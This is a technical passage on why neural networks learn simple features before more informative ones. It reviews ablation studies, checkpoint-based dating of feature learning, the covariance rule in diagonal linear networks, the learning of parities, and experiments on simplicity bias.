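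In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann gave several features the same role in the task and measured how strongly the network represented each. Their measure was the share of the variance in the network's activity that a linear regression on the feature explains. In the two-output experiment described earlier, the easy feature is the value of a single bit, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other bits is odd.

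The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had finished learning it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. A researcher who tracked variance during training could therefore conclude that the network was still learning the easy feature when it was learning the hard one.

Learning order accounts for only part of the gap between the two features. Another part seems to arise because the hard feature can be computed in many ways. A network may represent intermediate patterns among the four bits, which a regression on the final answer misses. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann counted all activity that depended on the four bits, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in networks that had learned both at once. Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally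 difficult features present in half.

Image networks with residual connections, which let information skip past layers, had the opposite bias. They represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though colour was the easiest feature to learn and shape the slowest. Ranking the features by strength would have nearly reversed the order in which the networks learned them.

To test whether the representations affected the network's output, the experimenters computed the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could flip the network's output for that feature on every input without changing its output for the other feature. The hard feature required a smaller change than the easy one because its representation accounted for less of the variance.

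Strength can still affect later learning. New classifiers trained on these activations to predict a label from both features favoured the easy feature when both were highly predictive, but relied on the two equally when predictivity was low.

### Removing units and latents

Researchers can test what a network uses internally by ablating a unit, which means fixing its activity at a constant value, and measuring how much the network's performance drops. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether the units most closely tied to a class matter most. They studied a small network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection).

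They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and b is its average activity for all other classes. A unit active for only one class scores 1, and one with the same average for every class scores 0.

The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and how much the loss rose when it was ablated was 0.095 for MNIST and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

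A unit can carry information about many classes without being selective for any of them, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information. It was also generally a poor predictor of a unit's importance, although the results were a little less consistent, with mutual information and importance somewhat related in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network. This is fairly direct evidence against using a mutual information ranking to predict how much a network relies on single units. Selectivity and mutual information can also move in opposite directions. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales activity during training, made units less selective but increased their mutual information with the class.

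The amount of damage depends on which constant the units are set to. Morcos and colleagues used zero, after finding that setting units to their average activity did more damage. Someone who compared two studies with different constants could mistake the effect of the constant for a difference between the networks.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), however, found that single units matter for the accuracy of particular classes, even if they contribute little to overall accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews several conflicting studies and suggests that ablating one unit at a time could explain the conflict. In one of those studies, ablating single units supported the result of Morcos and colleagues, but ablating many together suggested that selective units were beneficial. Redundancy could produce this pattern. If either of two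 units is enough to carry a feature, removing only one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

The same question arises for the latents of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so running the network on the reconstruction changes its output somewhat even before any latent is removed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore measures a latent's effect as the difference between the network's output with the full reconstruction and its output with that latent removed from the reconstruction.

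*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares such effects with the changes predicted by a simple linear classifier. Often the classifier predicted almost no change, but removing the latent had a noticeable effect. In 213 of 217 such cases, the latent was never active at the last position in the text, the only position the classifier read. In another 11% to 24% of comparisons, the predicted and measured effects had opposite signs. The paper describes this analysis as post hoc, but it suggests one way a ranking of latents can go wrong: a score computed at one position does not measure what a latent does elsewhere.

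Interventions can also mislead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests them on a small artificial model whose true features are known. It divides the drop in the targeted feature's output by the average change in all the others, and treats a ratio near 1 as a sign that the intervention did no better than general damage. In one check, an intervention pushed the model in the wrong direction, into a range where its output function returns zero. The measured effect was therefore exactly zero, even though the model was using the feature.

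### Dating a feature from saved checkpoints

To find out when a network learned a feature, researchers save copies of its weights during training, called checkpoints, and run the same test for the feature on each. They can then date the learning to the first checkpoint whose score passes some threshold.

The order in which a network appears to learn features can depend on the accuracy threshold used to count a feature as learned. Suppose the network outputs features A and B separately. Its accuracy on A climbs to 70% by step 1,000 but reaches 90% only at step 10,000, while its accuracy on B stays at chance until step 5,000 and then jumps to 99% by step 6,000. The network learned A first if the threshold is 70%, but B first if it is 90%. Features that require computing an XOR often behave somewhat like B. Publishing the whole curves lets readers apply their own threshold.

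Using a decodability threshold to decide when a feature was learned is even riskier. The easy feature was 98% decodable in the untrained network, so it would pass almost any threshold before training began and be counted as learned at step zero.

Low thresholds can also produce false positives. A network guessing at random on 100 balanced probes gets at least 60 right about 3% of the time. Over 50 checkpoints, it could easily pass a 60% threshold once by chance, so it is safer to require the score to stay above the threshold.

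The choice of measure can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose a network first learns to use the easy feature in the three-bit problem, with the right confidence, and later becomes the perfect reasoner. Flipping the easy feature moves the log-odds by 3.5 at both checkpoints, but randomising it raises the loss by about 0.88 bits at the earlier checkpoint and only 0.36 at the later one. Judged by loss alone, the network would seem to rely less on that feature at the later checkpoint.

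### How much a simpler classifier explains

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tracked learning order without naming any features in advance. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step.) They asked how much of a network's success a simpler classifier could account for at each point in training. If F is the network's decision, L is the simpler classifier's decision and Y is the label, their measure is

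μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

If the second term is zero, the network's decision adds no information about the label beyond what the simpler classifier's decision provides. The simpler classifier then explains all of the network's performance, and μ equals I(F;Y).

μ is more useful than the rate at which F and L agree or their mutual information, I(F;L). Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a network that copies a linear classifier but adds random noise. The noise lowers I(F;L), but μ still reflects that everything the network gets right comes from the linear classifier.

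The predictions of two accurate classifiers overlap somewhat even if the classifiers have nothing else in common. In the three-bit problem, suppose a network follows only the hard feature, and let L be the easy bit. Then I(F;Y) is 0.531 bits and I(F;Y|L) is 0.291 bits, so μ is 0.240 bits. The easy feature appears to explain 45% of the performance of a network that never uses it. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues compare each result with a null model, an artificial classifier that is as informative as the simpler one but makes its errors at random.

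They trained networks on four tasks with two labels each, repeating every experiment ten times. For three tasks, they used the best linear classifier for the labels. The remaining one, which separates the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, has many linear classifiers that do about equally well, so they fitted a linear classifier to the network's own decisions. They then computed μ/I(F;Y) at the moment when the network first became as informative as the linear classifier:

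| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 79% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 80% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 74% | 2% |
| Artificial data with a sine-wave boundary | 80% | 74% | 27% |

(The main text gives the 80% and 31% for the first-or-last-five task, but the detailed results list them under animals or objects.)

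Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier explains almost all of the improvement in the first epochs (passes through the training data). Their curves support this for much of the early phase, but by the end of that phase the classifier explains closer to three-quarters or four-fifths. The evidence is weakest for MNIST, where the null model already explains about half. The 2% for the first-or-last-five task makes the contrast look large, but a linear classifier with 58% accuracy carries only about 0.02 bits of information, and Nakkiran and colleagues chose the classifier in that task to match the network.

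After this phase, the network's accuracy kept rising, but μ levelled off near I(L;Y), the information that the linear classifier's predictions give about the label. Since μ also equals I(L;Y) − I(L;Y|F), the linear classifier's predictions then added almost no information about the label beyond what the network's predictions gave. The network had kept what the linear classifier got right while learning more, and this remained true even after it had fitted the training set perfectly.

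Nakkiran and colleagues prove a version of this retention for a linear model. One input coordinate matches the label except in a fraction p of examples. Each example also has a nonzero value in one of many other coordinates, which acts like the patient number in the previous section. A model could memorise the training set through these coordinates and do no better than chance on new data. But if the initial weights on them are small enough, and the initial weight on the useful coordinate isn't too negative, SGD fits every training example and still reaches an accuracy of about 1 − p on new ones. The starting point matters in practice too. When they started a small network from weights fitted partly to random labels, further training didn't improve its accuracy on new data.

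They also went beyond linear classifiers, comparing an 18-layer network on the first-or-last-five task with simpler networks of two, four and six layers. Early on, each simpler network explained most of the large network's performance (68%, 72% and 72%, compared with 20%, 31% and 40% for the null models). The simpler networks then levelled off in turn, starting with the two-layer network. The phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks, perhaps because the number of layers is only a rough measure of simplicity.

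The early network's decisions agree with a linear classifier's on typical inputs, but the network may still be nonlinear, with a decision boundary that is far from straight elsewhere. μ can also miss continued reliance on a feature, because it uses only the network's decisions. For example, the perfect reasoner always follows the hard feature, so the easy feature would explain just 45% of its performance, the same as for a network that ignores the easy feature.

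The results are mixed for the guess that networks learn the most informative feature first. The networks began with a linear function that was less informative than their final one, which counts against the guess. But they came close to the most informative linear function before moving beyond linear functions, so information may matter more among functions of similar complexity. Nakkiran and colleagues left open why training begins with a linear phase.

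## Why gradient descent learns some features before others

Networks whose training equations can be solved help explain why training often begins with a nearly linear phase. In these networks, we can calculate when each feature starts to affect the output and compare the resulting order with the mutual information ranking.

### The covariance rule

A diagonal linear network gives each input coordinate x_i two weights and multiplies them:

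f(x) = Σ u_i v_i x_i.

It can only compute what an ordinary linear model can, but it trains differently, because gradient descent adjusts u_i and v_i separately.

Code the label y as +1 or −1, with both equally common, and let the loss be half the average squared error. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then changes the weights at the rates

du_i/dt = v_i E[x_i(y − f)] and dv_i/dt = u_i E[x_i(y − f)],

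where E is the average over the training data. If all the weights start at a small size α, the output f is close to zero, and the average E[x_i(y − f)] is close to c_i = E[y x_i], the covariance between the coordinate and the label. Each weight grows in proportion to its partner, so both grow exponentially at rate |c_i|. Their product stays negligible until about

t_i = ln(1/α) / |c_i|,

the coordinate's escape time, and then quickly approaches its final value.

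Suppose the input in the three-bit problem supplies the XOR as a single bit, so that a linear network can use it. The easy feature agrees with the label 85% of the time, so its covariance with the label is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The hard feature agrees 90% of the time, so its covariance is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The network therefore learns the hard feature first, as the mutual information ranking predicts.

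The easy feature then grows more slowly, because once the network uses the hard feature, the remaining error y − f is smaller and its covariance with the easy feature is only 0.25. The easy feature keeps its earlier growth but escapes at 1.75 ln(1/α) instead of 1.43 ln(1/α).

Now double the scale of the easy feature, so that its values are +2 and −2. Its covariance with the label becomes 1.40 and the order reverses:

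| Values of the easy feature | Easy feature's covariance | Hard feature's covariance | Easy feature escapes at | Hard feature escapes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.75 ln(1/α) | 1.25 ln(1/α) |
| +2 and −2 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.71 ln(1/α) | 1.76 ln(1/α) |

In both rows, the easy feature has 0.390 bits of mutual information with the label and the hard one has 0.531, because rescaling a feature doesn't change its mutual information. Any scale factor above 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14, reverses the learning order. Both networks still end up computing the same function, 0.37 times the easy feature plus 0.59 times the hard one (in the original coding), so the change of scale affects the learning order but not how much the trained network relies on each feature.

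The diagonal network learns the features at different times because it has two weights per coordinate. In a linear model with one weight per coordinate, the weights start growing at steady rates of 0.70 and 0.80, so both features affect the output almost immediately. In the diagonal network, growth compounds, so if α is one millionth, the easy feature's coefficient is only about 0.03 when the hard feature escapes.

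Pesme and Flammarion first showed that this step-by-step description becomes exact as α approaches zero. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives the same sequence from a more general theory.

The rule also holds in some linear networks where every hidden unit is connected to every input. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) study one in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, with whitened inputs, meaning that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same scale. The features are directions in the input, and a direction's strength σ is a singular value of the matrix of covariances between inputs and outputs. By time s ln(1/ρ), where ρ is roughly the square of the initial weight size, the network has learned the directions with σ above 1/(2s). The escape time is therefore the same as before, with σ in place of |c_i|.

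Martin and colleagues also show that the network's internal directions align with the data well before the loss begins to fall. A researcher who used this alignment to judge when the network learned its features would pick too early a time, because the features don't yet affect the output.

### When covariance and mutual information agree

If a feature takes the values +1 and −1 and its errors are spread evenly over both classes, its covariance with a balanced label is 2p − 1, where p is how often it agrees with the label. Its mutual information with the label is 1 − h(p), where h is the binary entropy in bits. Both increase with p when p is above one half, so they rank such features in the same order.

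This depends on several conditions:

- The network can use each feature linearly.
- The features have the same scale.
- The features make their errors in similar patterns.
- The features don't largely repeat each other.

The pattern of errors affects which feature the network learns first, even when two features have the same variance. The earlier feature that reveals the label in half of all cases and is zero in the rest carries 0.5 bits of information about the label. A feature that agrees with the label 86% of the time carries only 0.42 bits. When both are scaled to a variance of 1, the revealing feature has a covariance of 0.71 with the label and the other has 0.72, so the network learns the less informative feature slightly sooner.

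Correlated features keep their order if their errors are unrelated once the label is fixed, because learning one feature shrinks the covariances of all the others with the remaining error by the same factor. The order can change if features repeat each other's errors. Suppose a third feature is a copy of the hard one with 2.5% of its values flipped. It agrees with the label 88% of the time and carries 0.47 bits, which puts it second in the ranking. But once the network has learned the hard feature, the copy has zero covariance with the remaining error. In the limit of small initial weights, the network learns the easy feature next and never learns the copy.

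### Plateaus and sudden drops

When all the weights are zero, the loss is far from its minimum but the gradient is zero. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls in some directions away from it. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) describes how training from very small weights can pass through a series of saddles. The weights stay near the first one until they move off in a direction that lowers the loss, which then drops suddenly. If the network can't yet fit the data, the weights approach another saddle with a lower loss, and the process repeats. The loss curve then looks like a staircase, and each drop corresponds to a new feature.

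Kunin and colleagues predict the order and timing of these drops in two-layer networks. They divide the hidden neurons into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero. A dormant neuron's utility is

U(θ) = E[f_θ(x) r(x)],

where f_θ is the neuron's contribution to the output when its weights have total length 1, and r is the part of the target that the active neurons don't yet explain. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

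1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction with the highest utility it can reach. It also grows, at a rate that depends on its utility, until the first neuron becomes large enough to affect the output.
2. That neuron joins the active ones, which adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes r, and so the utilities of the neurons that are still dormant.

In a diagonal linear network, the highest possible utility of a coordinate is half the absolute value of its covariance with the remaining error, which again gives the covariance rule. Dormant neurons keep the growth they accumulate during earlier plateaus, so the easy feature in the example had a head start after the hard one escaped.

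Kunin and colleagues also apply the method to addition modulo 20, where only the remainder after division by 20 counts. The network receives each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern and must output the pattern shifted by the sum of the numbers. In one experiment, the pattern consisted of three cosine waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

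Mutual information does not predict this order. The two strongest waves have frequencies of 1 and 3. When computed from the sum, both take the same 11 values, and each value occurs as often in one wave as in the other, because multiplying by 3 only rearranges the 20 possible remainders. Each wave therefore carries about 3.42 bits about the answer. But in the theory, the estimated time for a neuron to become active from a given starting size is proportional to the inverse cube of the wave's strength, so it is eight times as long for the wave that is half as strong.

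Chance differences in the initial weights also matter more in deeper networks. According to Bantzis and colleagues, as the initial weight size α shrinks, the time to escape the first saddle grows logarithmically in a two-layer network but as a power of 1/α in deeper ones. For a diagonal network with four weights per coordinate, their formula gives an escape time proportional to 1/(α_i² |c_i|), where α_i is the initial size of coordinate i's weights. If the easy feature's weights started 10% larger than the hard feature's, the easy feature would escape first, because 1.21 × 0.70 ≈ 0.85 exceeds the hard feature's 0.80.

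Bantzis and colleagues study deep networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They prove that along the fastest route out of the first saddle, the later layers' activity depends almost entirely on a single number computed from the input. This suggests that such a network starts by learning something close to one feature, although the early layers may compute it nonlinearly. What happens at later saddles is still a conjecture.

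A network can learn features in sequence even when its loss curve is smooth. In Martin and colleagues' network, the number of features grows with input size, and the drops in loss from learning each feature merge into a continuous decline.

### Why the XOR has a late start

In the original three-bit problem, the network receives the two bits of the XOR separately, and neither covaries with the label. The covariance rule for linear networks therefore gives no escape time for the hard feature.

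Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, analyse networks that can learn such features. They train one layer at a time from very small weights, with the smallest weights in the last layers. If z is the input to a layer and w is the weights of one of its neurons, the early change in w is approximately proportional to

a E[y z] + b E[y z zᵀ] w,

where a and b are random numbers set by the neuron's initial state. The vector E[y z] contains the covariance of each coordinate with the label. The matrix E[y z zᵀ] does the same for products of two coordinates.

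For the three-bit problem, with bits coded as +1 and −1, the vector is (0.70, 0, 0), so it points to the easy feature and gives no sign of the XOR. The matrix does detect the XOR, because its only nonzero entries are the two that pair the second bit with the third. Both are −0.80, and they are negative because the product of two bits is −1 when the bits differ. The matrix's strongest directions are the sum and the difference of these two bits. The difference is 0 when the bits match and +2 or −2 when they don't, so a neuron that squares the difference computes the XOR. The next layer can then use the result as an ordinary linear feature.

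The vector term pushes each neuron towards the easy feature however small the neuron's weights are, but the matrix term's push towards the XOR is multiplied by w. If the initial weights are around 0.001, the push towards the XOR starts out roughly a thousand times weaker, apart from the random factors, and takes time to catch up even though the XOR has the larger covariance. This is one explanation for the linear phase that Nakkiran and colleagues observed.

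The theory also specifies how a feature's scale matters in a nonlinear network. Dandi and colleagues show that the matrix term selects the features φ that maximise |E[y φ(x)²]|, subject to a limit on the size of the weights that compute φ from the previous layer. This favours features that predict the label and that the layer can give large values using small weights. Doubling the easy feature's scale in the diagonal network made large values easier to reach, since the same weights then produced twice the output.

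The number of training examples also matters. A layer estimates the two averages from data, and random variation makes some useless directions look predictive. According to Dandi and colleagues, a feature becomes learnable once its true correlation with the label exceeds this noise, which shrinks roughly as the square root of D/n, where n is the number of examples and D is the effective number of directions to choose from. In an experiment on separating animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, individual directions emerged near the predicted sample sizes.

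Depth helps when each layer makes the next useful feature easier to detect. Dandi and colleagues construct a target from hidden variables that are quadratic in the d input coordinates. A method that cannot adapt its features needs on the order of d^4 examples to do better than guessing. Their layer-by-layer method needs about d^2.5 examples in the version they tested, because it first recovers the hidden variables and then solves a simpler problem.

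### Parities of more than two bits

The XOR is a parity of two bits. A parity of k bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the bits are random and the label is their parity, the parity carries one full bit of information about the label for any k. But for k of 3 or more, both the vector and the matrix in Dandi and colleagues' theory are zero, so the first layer has only noise to select from. Their paper leaves higher-order terms, which could detect such parities, to future work.

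*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) uses a quantity called the leap to estimate how long these targets take to learn. Any function of bits coded as +1 and −1 is a sum of products of bits. The function's leap is the largest number of new bits that any one product adds when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each product adds one bit to those already used. The single product x₁x₂x₃, a parity of three bits, has a leap of 3.

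For d input bits, only a few of which matter, they conjecture that SGD with a fresh example at each step needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Leaving out constants as well, the numbers for 100 input bits are:

| Bits in the parity | Mutual information with the label | SGD steps | Steps for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | d | 100 |
| 2 | 1 bit | d | 100 |
| 3 | 1 bit | d² | 10,000 |
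| 4 | 1 bit | d³ | 1,000,000 |

Training time grows quickly with the number of bits in the parity because a randomly initialised neuron's output correlates only weakly with a particular product of many bits. With d input bits, the gradient's initial correlation with each relevant bit of a k-bit parity is on the order of d^(−(k−1)/2). For d = 100, that is 1 for a single bit, 0.1 for an XOR of two bits and 0.001 for a parity of four.

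A single bit and an XOR have the same exponent, so the leap alone doesn't explain why a network would learn the easy feature first in the three-bit problem. The XOR's weaker initial signal may still delay learning it through constants and logarithmic factors that the exponent doesn't include. If the hard feature were a parity of three bits, the exponents would differ too.

How long a network takes to learn a parity also depends on what else the target contains. A four-bit parity takes about d³ steps to learn on its own, but only about d steps when it is the last term of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. The network first learns x₁ from that bit's correlation with the label, which makes x₂ easier to find, and so on. Abbe and colleagues trained a network in 100 dimensions on a sum of four products, the longest with 14 bits. The network learned the products in order, and its loss fell in stages.

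They prove the conjecture only for a class of functions of normally distributed inputs, learned by two-layer networks trained one layer at a time with restricted gradient steps. They also expect reusing examples to reduce the data needed to about d^(leap/2), which for the parity of four bits means 10,000 examples instead of a million.

### Theorems on simplicity bias in two-layer networks

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove a result that applies to almost any dataset with two labels. They assume a two-layer network with a very slightly smoothed ReLU, cross-entropy loss, gradient flow and very small initial weights. Early in training, the neurons then evolve almost independently, each guided by

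G(v) = ½ E[y · max(v·x, 0)],

where v is the direction of the neuron's input weights and has length 1. The neurons that come to matter line up with the directions where G is most strongly positive or negative. All others stay much smaller. However many neurons the network has, it behaves like a small one with a neuron for each of these directions. Under a mild condition on the data, this lasts until the weights are no longer small.

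G can be worked out by hand for an input containing just the three bits of the example. The direction that puts weight only on the easy bit gives the largest value, |G| = 0.175. The best direction that also uses the XOR puts most of its weight on the two hard bits and some on the easy one, and gives |G| = 0.160. (The theorem requires shorter inputs, which reduces both values by the same factor.) A network with small enough initial weights therefore learns the easy feature first, even though it carries less information.

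The easy feature's lead is narrow, however. A neuron's weights grow exponentially at a rate of |G|, so even if they start at one millionth, the XOR neurons are about a third as large as the easy ones when the easy ones reach a size of 1. By the same calculation, the order reverses only if the XOR's covariance with the label is at least 4/3 of the easy feature's. Here, the XOR would have to agree with the label about 96.7% of the time, and it would then carry 0.79 bits, about twice as much as the easy feature.

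Tsoy and Konstantinov also consider XOR-like data with no easier alternative. The examples form four clusters around the ends of two perpendicular axes, and each axis has its own label. The important neurons settle into four directions, one per cluster. If the clusters are tight, a network with 20 neurons finds all four directions about 99% of the time. At the end of training, the network depends only on these directions, but the proof assumes that a four-neuron version converges in a particular way. Their experiments support this assumption.

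One experiment tested the late stage of training on composite images with a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. During training, the digit and the photograph always indicated the same class, so they were equally informative. The pairs were then shuffled, and a lightly regularised linear classifier was trained to identify the photograph's class from the network's last-layer activity. Its accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256 of the network's training. An unregularised classifier lost no accuracy but needed much larger weights, which suggests that the network still carried the information about the photograph, but more weakly.

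Morwani and colleagues prove a stronger result about the features a network finally relies on. Their theorem makes the following assumptions about the data:

- The input coordinates are independent once the label is fixed.
- A single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes perfectly, with a sufficiently wide gap.
- No threshold on any other coordinate does so, but at least one other coordinate determines the label through a nonlinear rule.

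The network has one hidden layer of infinite width, and its initial weights are small enough for it to learn features. If gradient flow converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the coordinate with the threshold, no matter how many other coordinates could also determine the label.

Every coordinate that determines the label has the same mutual information with it, yet the network uses only one. The theorem describes only the end of training, so it doesn't establish the order in which the network learned features. It also requires features that each predict the label perfectly, so it doesn't apply to the three-bit problem, where ignoring either feature would make the predictions worse.

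### The effect of the optimiser

The learning order can change even if the data and the network stay the same. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a variant of gradient descent designed to find flat regions of the loss. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, study SAM in a two-layer diagonal linear network. Their main analysis uses a single training example with label +1 and coordinates μ_j, so each coordinate's covariance with the label is simply μ_j. After a change of time scale that applies equally to all coordinates, gradient flow increases coordinate j's coefficient at a relative rate of 2μ_j, and the strongest coordinate leads. SAM changes the rate to

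2μ_j (1 − ρμ_j/n), where n = √(2 Σ μ_j² w_j²)

and w_j is the current weight on coordinate j, the same in both layers. When the weights are small, n is small, and the factor in brackets slows down the strong coordinates most.

For example, two coordinates with strengths of 0.70 and 0.80 and initial weights of 0.9ρ grow at rates of 1.40 and 1.60 under gradient flow. Under sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the rates are about 0.68 and 0.65, so the weaker coordinate grows faster at first. Once n exceeds 1.5ρ, the stronger one grows faster.

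Moon and colleagues show this shift in an example with five coordinates, where the largest coefficient belongs to each coordinate in turn, from weakest to strongest. The shift occurs only for a range of initial weights. With larger initial weights, the strongest coordinate has the largest coefficient throughout, and with smaller ones, every coefficient shrinks towards zero and the network learns nothing. If the loss does go to zero and the direction of the coefficients settles, SAM eventually favours the same solution as gradient descent, so again only the learning order changes.

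Moon and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments with several training examples and deeper diagonal networks. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, heat maps showed that SAM emphasised faint and background pixels more than gradient descent did. This is consistent with the other experiments, though the heat maps are only qualitative evidence.

None of these theories covers Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. A simplified Adam that doesn't average over past steps uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. In the diagonal network, the easy and hard features would then start growing at the same speed whatever their covariances, so doubling the easy feature's scale would give it no head start. Real Adam does average over past steps, so this only suggests that the covariance rule may not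 carry over.

Large initial weights put the network in the kernel regime, where its internal features hardly change during training and a fixed kernel determines which patterns it fits first. Hermann and colleagues use a kernel of this kind to analyse availability. In this regime, small products in the target no longer help the network find larger ones. Abbe and colleagues cite results showing that any kernel method needs at least on the order of d⁴ examples or features to learn a target containing a product of four bits, whether or not the target also contains smaller products.

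Deep networks normally train all their layers together, and no theory described here follows that process from beginning to end. Dandi and colleagues train one layer at a time, and Bantzis and colleagues follow training only as far as the first saddle. On the animals-and-vehicles task, Dandi and colleagues' method matched networks trained one layer at a time by gradient descent early in training, and it did better when data or training time was limited. They present it as a simplified model of feature learning, not as a replacement for ordinary training.

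## Experiments that set a more informative feature against an easier one

Under the theories above, a network can learn an easy feature before a more informative one. To test this, researchers have built artificial datasets that let them control how much information each feature carries about the label and how hard the feature is to extract. The experiments in this section date from 2020 to 2023.

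### Features that each determine the label

If several features each determine a balanced label, each carries one bit about it and they tie in the mutual information ranking. Shah and colleagues built such a case with inputs of 50 numbers. One is a linear feature, which lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other. The other 49 are harder because their values fall into five separate bands that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes takes four cuts instead of one. A random rotation then mixes all the features across the input coordinates.

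A second dataset combines one five-band feature with 49 seven-band features. In a third, each image has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck.

After training a network, Shah and colleagues randomised either the simplest feature or all the others and measured how well the network's output still separated the classes. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing.

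| Training data | Simplest feature randomised | All harder features randomised |
|---|---|---|
| One linear feature, 49 five-band features | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-band feature, 49 seven-band features | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit above photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Every network tested relied entirely on the simplest feature. These included fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the first two datasets and four standard image networks on the third. Randomising the harder features barely changed even the networks' confidence, so the networks were not relying on those features in a way that accuracy failed to detect.

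The networks could have learned the harder features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the others. One image network reached 95.4% on the photographs alone. Using 249 hard features instead of 49 made no difference.

Shah and colleagues got the same result with a different kind of test, in which they searched for a single small change that would flip a network's answers when added to any input. For a network trained on the composite images, 99.3% of that change fell on the digit.

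The result also held for Adam and another common optimiser, for four activation functions, and for initial weights between a tenth and ten times their usual size. The theories in the previous section mostly assume gradient descent from very small weights, so the preference for simple features seems to extend beyond the conditions they cover.

Shah and colleagues also prove a result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and an input made up of one linear feature, one three-band feature and many noise coordinates. After a fixed number of training steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, and its weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the input size. The three-band feature has no covariance with the label because its outer bands lie symmetrically on either side of zero, so the network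 starts learning it late, as it does with the XOR.

When features are equally simple and equally informative, which ones a network learns depends on chance. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with only five-band features, using few enough examples that each network reached about 75% accuracy on new data. Different networks relied on different features, so averaging the outputs of ten networks raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

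None of this contradicts the ranking, since a tie makes no prediction.

### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen looked for a similar preference in images. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours with one of ten textures. Before training two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, they tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The classifier decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

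They then trained the networks on images in which two features always occurred in fixed pairs, so that either feature determined the label. With colour and shape paired, colour was nearly perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, while shape was less decodable in some layers than before training. With shape and texture paired, the trained network favoured shape. The preferences therefore matched the order of decodability in the untrained network.

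These image experiments measured which features the networks represented rather than which ones they used. Testing the networks on images with conflicting features, such as a shape in the wrong colour, would have shown more directly which features they relied on.

In another experiment, one feature determined the label and a second matched the label in some of the images, with a match rate that varied from 10% to 90%. With seven equally common classes, the second feature's mutual information with the label rises from almost zero to about 2 bits over this range. But its decodability hardly changed, and was generally at or below its level in the untrained network until the match rate became very high. A plausible reason is that the first feature already determines the label, so the second feature's mutual information with the label, conditional on the first, is zero at every match rate.

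### When the less informative feature wins

To break the tie in the ranking, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature. It reveals the label in 90% of examples and is uninformative in the other 10%, so its predictivity is 95% and it carries 0.9 bits. The other 49 features each have seven bands and carry a full bit, so they all rank above the linear feature.

Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks of different sizes on 40,000 examples and chose the best of 180 training configurations for each. The networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on new data. Randomising the linear feature reduced this to about 50%, so the networks could not fall back on the seven-band features. Networks trained on the seven-band features alone reached approximately 100%.

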